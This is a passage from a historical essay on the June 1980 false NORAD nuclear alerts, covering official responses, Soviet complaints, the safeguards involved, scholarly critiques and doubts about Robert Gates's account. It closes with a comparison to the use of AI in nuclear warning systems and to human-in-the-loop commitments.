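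Bowsher also said that NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts processed data differently, so they could produce different assessments from identical readings. The Air Force had recognised this in 1980, but about half of the differences remained five years later. An officer who compared the two displays, as SAC's new rule required, could therefore find a disagreement even when every component was working.

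## Whether the alerts were a near miss

### What officials said in private and in public

On 7 June 1980, the day after the second alert, Brown told Carter in a Department of Defense memorandum that he considered the situation "very serious". He also wrote that the United States would take no offensive action on false information, so he did not mean that war had been close. He worried that officers who had seen several false alarms might ignore a real one, and that the Soviet leadership might form a low opinion of American command and control, which he considered essential to deterrence. The Pentagon would therefore be "brutally honest internally" but make its repairs with "a minimum of publicity".

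Six days later Brown sent Carter suggested answers to questions about the alerts. According to these, there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on the basis of ambiguous computer information, and starting a few engines was far less than the 1960s practice of keeping armed bombers in the air.

Brown could not have known that there was "no chance." He had written in November 1979, in the account that Odom passed on for the President, that new rules on connecting the test computer eliminated the possibility of another such incident. Four months later, test data reached the command posts as real twice more, though by other routes, and in June a hardware fault produced false missiles without any test data. None of these errors came close to launching a weapon, but the Pentagon was evidently poor at predicting how the system would fail next.

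Carter had not been fully reassured in November either. He noted on Brown's written account that the false alarm "should have been reported to me immediately", according to the source notes in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*. David Aaron, the deputy national security adviser, complained that he could not tell from the account what had happened. After the alert of 3 June, Brzezinski told Carter that the "mysteries in this incident" had disturbed the Pentagon enough for Under Secretary William Perry to lead a much wider review.

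Hart and Goldwater were firmer than Brown's private memorandum. They wrote that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war, and that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people had corrected the electronics' errors. GAO, by contrast, wrote of a near international crisis. Its inquiry concerned NORAD's computers and how the Air Force had bought them, not the steps between a warning and a launch, so the phrase carries less weight than the senators' judgement. It is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because a false alert could cause a crisis with Moscow without bringing anyone close to firing a missile.

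### Odom's call for an outside inquiry

A few days after the second alert, Odom, the White House aide who monitored warning calls, urged Brzezinski to set up a commission at once. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he wrote that the Joint Chiefs and SAC "cannot be left to review the problems alone" and that an in-house review by Brown would not convince critics.

His motives were partly political. He suggested James Schlesinger, a Republican and former Secretary of Defense, as chairman. Appointing Schlesinger would make the inquiry look bipartisan and keep him from criticising Carter in public over the summer of an election year.

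But Odom also had a serious complaint about the war plan, which he compared to the German and Russian plans of 1914. Nobody could reverse those plans once they had begun, and they were unrelated to any country's war aims. He wanted command posts that could survive a very large attack, so that a President could respond at a time of his own choosing and "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD." A false warning would matter much less if a President had hours to decide.

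By mid-July Odom had changed his mind about inquiries. Stuart Eizenstat, Carter's domestic policy adviser, thought a White House study of accidental nuclear war might help politically. Odom (1980), in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*, replied that the Pentagon had already done a large study and that the matter belonged there. He added that a new study might start "debates we cannot win" about the weakness of US command and communications.

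The two memoranda are hard to reconcile on the merits. After the first, the Pentagon brought in outside computer experts and the senators began their investigation, which may have satisfied him. However, he had asked Brzezinski in June to fix the same weakness he did not want debated in July, so his opposition to the study is not evidence that he had come to think the system was safe.

### The Soviet complaints

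According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter within a week of the November 1979 false alarm that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that there should be no errors in such matters. He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders at the time. Carter also complained that they had not been told.

The United States replied that Brezhnev's message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply insulting. In a memorandum addressed to the Secretary of State, who may never have received it, he wrote that false alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me."

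Odom and others suspected that Moscow was using the false alarm for propaganda. NATO was about to decide whether to station new American nuclear missiles in Europe, and a memorandum published by the Office of the Historian warned that a Soviet campaign over the false alarm could make approval less likely. Their suspicion was reasonable, but Moscow could have been frightened by the incident and also wanted to exploit it.

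In June 1980 the Soviet news agency TASS published critical commentaries. Bartholomew warned Secretary of State Edmund Muskie to expect a sharper official protest than in November, because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had since soured relations. Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko raised the alerts with the US ambassador in Moscow, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, asked Muskie about them on 16 June. Muskie answered that false signals created no "danger of war" because of the "interposition of human judgment."

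Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see the American alert on their own warning systems and respond, which could set off a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official would not rule it out, and said only that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

The June alerts gave Soviet officers little to react to. Bombers with their engines running looked much as they did in SAC's frequent drills, and the only aircraft that took off was a command post without nuclear weapons. None of the American papers mentions any Soviet military response. The danger would have been greater if SAC had sent its bombers into the air.

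### How many safeguards remained

Bartholomew told Muskie that there was no serious risk of a mistaken attack because the computer was only a "burglar alarm" with no direct role in decisions to retaliate. That is correct, and it is the best argument against calling the alerts a near miss. A launch would have required NORAD's commander to judge that an attack was likely, the duty officers to bring in the President, and the President to give an order. None of this happened on either day. NORAD reported each time that there was no attack, and nobody woke Carter.

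NORAD's commanders had a good record of rejecting false alarms. A White House summary written before the 1979 alarms recorded seven false alarms since 1960, the latest in December 1976. Each time, the commander reported "no" confidence in the warning.

The October 1979 false alarm was less reassuring, because NORAD expressed high confidence during the Oregon radar's false report. Odom told Brzezinski afterwards that the White House could have put him and the President on the line instantly, but that the data were too uncertain for either of them to make a confident decision. Involving more senior people does not make a warning more reliable if they all depend on the same data and have less time to examine it.

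In June 1980 the duty officers had much better evidence, because no sensor had reported a missile. So although many safeguards failed, including the error checks, the software trap and SAC's procedure for alerting its crews, those meant to keep a warning from leading to war were hardly tested. The alerts were a near miss in the broad sense that some safeguards failed and others prevented the harm, but not in the sense that war was one or two mistakes away.

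### The same fault on a worse day

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the outcome depended partly on luck. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the false alerts could have turned out much worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or serious political tension, because officers might have been jumpier and launched bombers "or worse".

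A Soviet missile test during the false alert would have weakened the officers' main reason for disbelieving their screens, because the sensors would have shown real missiles in flight. The chance that a test flight would overlap with the 18 minutes of false displays on 3 June was only about one in 200, assuming that the 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year were spread evenly and each flight lasted half an hour.

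Most tests flew in harmless directions, so they would also have done little to support the false numbers. Tests that looked threatening were even rarer, but the Soviets launched missiles from the Kuril Islands one evening in March 1980, and according to Odom, the track of one was enough to bring about a Threat Assessment Conference. Had the multiplexer failed that evening, the sensors would have shown four missiles and the screens perhaps 200. Officers could still have seen the mismatch, but they could not have concluded that nothing had been launched.

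Political tension is the more worrying half of Sagan's argument. A crisis can last for weeks, so a random fault is much more likely to occur during one than during a half-hour missile flight. In a crisis, people would also expect an attack, and both sides might already have forces in the air or at sea. It is hard to say how much this would have changed the officers' behaviour. The sensors would still have shown no missiles, but the officers might have been slower to trust them and quicker to order the bombers to take off.

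Sagan also objected to the Pentagon's explanations of its false alarms. Officials blamed a 46-cent chip or someone who had loaded the wrong tape, but he saw the errors as symptoms of a badly designed command system. He considered such failures "normal accidents", which complex systems will produce from time to time however careful their operators are. He thought officials had persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof.

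This criticism is a little unfair to Brown, who told Carter plainly that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert, and who blamed weak software checks as well as the chip. It fits the public statements better. On 4 June, before anyone knew the cause, the Pentagon gave Congress a summary assuring the committee chairmen that the staff had "performed well". But the procedures had sent out bomber crews over an error that the crews' own headquarters could recognize.

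### Launch under attack

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, was more concerned about the war plan than about the computers. In the late 1970s the United States added an option called launch under attack, which would let the President fire land-based missiles before incoming warheads could destroy them. According to the National Security Archive, Blair thought the option weakened an older safeguard, the need to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already occurred.

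The danger of a false warning depends on how long a President is willing to wait before launching. If the President waits until warheads explode, the warning will prove false when none do. A President who wants to launch before then has to decide while the only evidence is on a screen. The United States could then have fired nuclear missiles in response to an error that another 20 minutes would have exposed.

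Odom had made much the same case at the White House in the autumn of 1979. In a memorandum against the option, he wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that an attack on the American missiles had begun, and that the American missiles would in any case hit empty Soviet silos. When he called for an outside inquiry in June 1980, he mentioned an earlier memorandum, probably this one, against an "option" whose name censors have removed.

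Blair's argument has led campaigners to demand that the United States take its Minuteman missiles, the main land-based force, off high alert. Defenders of the force can reply that during the June alerts the missiles were ready to launch, a warning arrived, and no one prepared to fire them. Launch under attack was an option that the President could have declined. The missiles' readiness also gave an enemy less reason to attack them by surprise.

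The reply is sound for June 1980, when the warning was not convincing enough to reach the President, but it does not settle what would happen with a more convincing one. In the false alarm of November 1979, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the launch control centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning of a massive attack. Blair's argument depends on events of that sort, in which a President might have had only a few minutes to decide.

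### The telephone call about 2,200 missiles

Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, told the most dramatic story about the June alerts in his 1996 memoir *From the Shadows*, but it may be about a different alert or may be inaccurate. In his account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski told him to confirm the attack and check that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back to say there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would soon be dead. He was about a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom rang again with the news that no other system had detected a launch.

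Gates said the cause was exercise tapes in the computer, which suggests November 1979. The National Security Archive used that date in 2012, as did Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). A month after the Global Issues paper, Kimball (2019) told the story in almost identical words in an arms control journal but dated it 3 June 1980.

The hour and the numbers fit June better than November. Hart and Goldwater put the start of the Threat Assessment Conference at about 2:50 a.m. SAC's screen had shown 200 submarine-launched missiles and later 2,020 land-based ones, for a total of 2,220. In November the screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to a 2020 publication by the National Security Archive. Carter also complained that nobody had told him about the November alert, which would be strange if Brzezinski had come within a minute of waking him over it.

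The same publication also casts doubt on the June date. It quotes Odom's comment to Brzezinski on the conference of 3 June: "I monitored the call last night – eerie". Odom would hardly have needed to tell him this if the two of them had spent the night dealing with the alert together. Brzezinski's own memorandum to Carter after the alert does not mention being woken.

The timing also fits the account poorly. If Odom joined the line when the Threat Assessment Conference began, as he had the previous October, NORAD had judged the data false nine minutes earlier and the false numbers had disappeared from the screens. In that case, he could have heard about 2,200 missiles, but not as a growing attack.

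Brzezinski or Gates may have merged several events. A warning call woke Odom at four in the morning in October 1979, the exercise data came from November, and the numbers look like June's. It is also possible that Brzezinski received a shorter call on 3 June. But the story is too uncertain to show that the June alerts came within a minute of a President's decision, and the official records of that night suggest they did not.

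### The comparison with artificial intelligence

The June alerts also come up in arguments about using AI to assess warnings of attack. Governments have mostly responded to that prospect by promising human control. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a President's decision on nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

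Humans were in the loop throughout June 1980 but did not prevent the alerts. On 3 June, SAC's controller sent crews to their aircraft while his team was finding out that the sensors showed nothing. He had to do it again three days later, although everyone knew by then that NORAD's messages could be wrong. The procedures assumed that a Soviet attack might come at any minute, so they did not let him act on his doubts. Officers bound by such procedures add little protection against false warnings from any kind of machine.

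This argument is limited because the checklist covered only steps that SAC could reverse. It was strict because taking those steps needlessly would do little harm. Nothing obliged a President to launch. The argument is much stronger when combined with Blair's, since a President with a few minutes and a prepared list of options would be in a position more like the controller's.

The June fault is a poor example of a machine's bad judgement, because the multiplexer assessed nothing and its errors were absurd enough to help the officers reject them. A better example is the false alarm of September 1983, when the Soviet warning system itself reported that American missiles had been launched and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was mistaken. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures involving AI, lists that case as *1983 Soviet nuclear false alarm incident* (2003),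 although the Soviet system was far simpler than what people now call AI.

An AI system that misread sensor data might produce a false alarm more like the one in November 1979 than those of June 1980, with plausible numbers of missiles on plausible tracks towards sensible targets. In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, Wright (2015) writes that the 1979 display had the unmistakable marks of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles. Fighters and the President's command aircraft took off in response to that alarm, whereas only Blue Eagle took off in response to the false numbers in June.

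In both cases the officers could compare the warning directly with the sensor data. That comparison would be much less useful if an AI system combined all the readings into a single assessment and officers saw only the result, or if they had the raw data but too little time to interpret it. The June duty officers would have been in the same position without the second display.

Automation could also have helped in 1980. A simple program that compared NORAD's messages with the satellite and radar feeds would have found the mismatch on 3 June before SAC's controller could sound the alarm. It would have needed only an independent source of data and permission to hold back the alert when the messages did not match that data.
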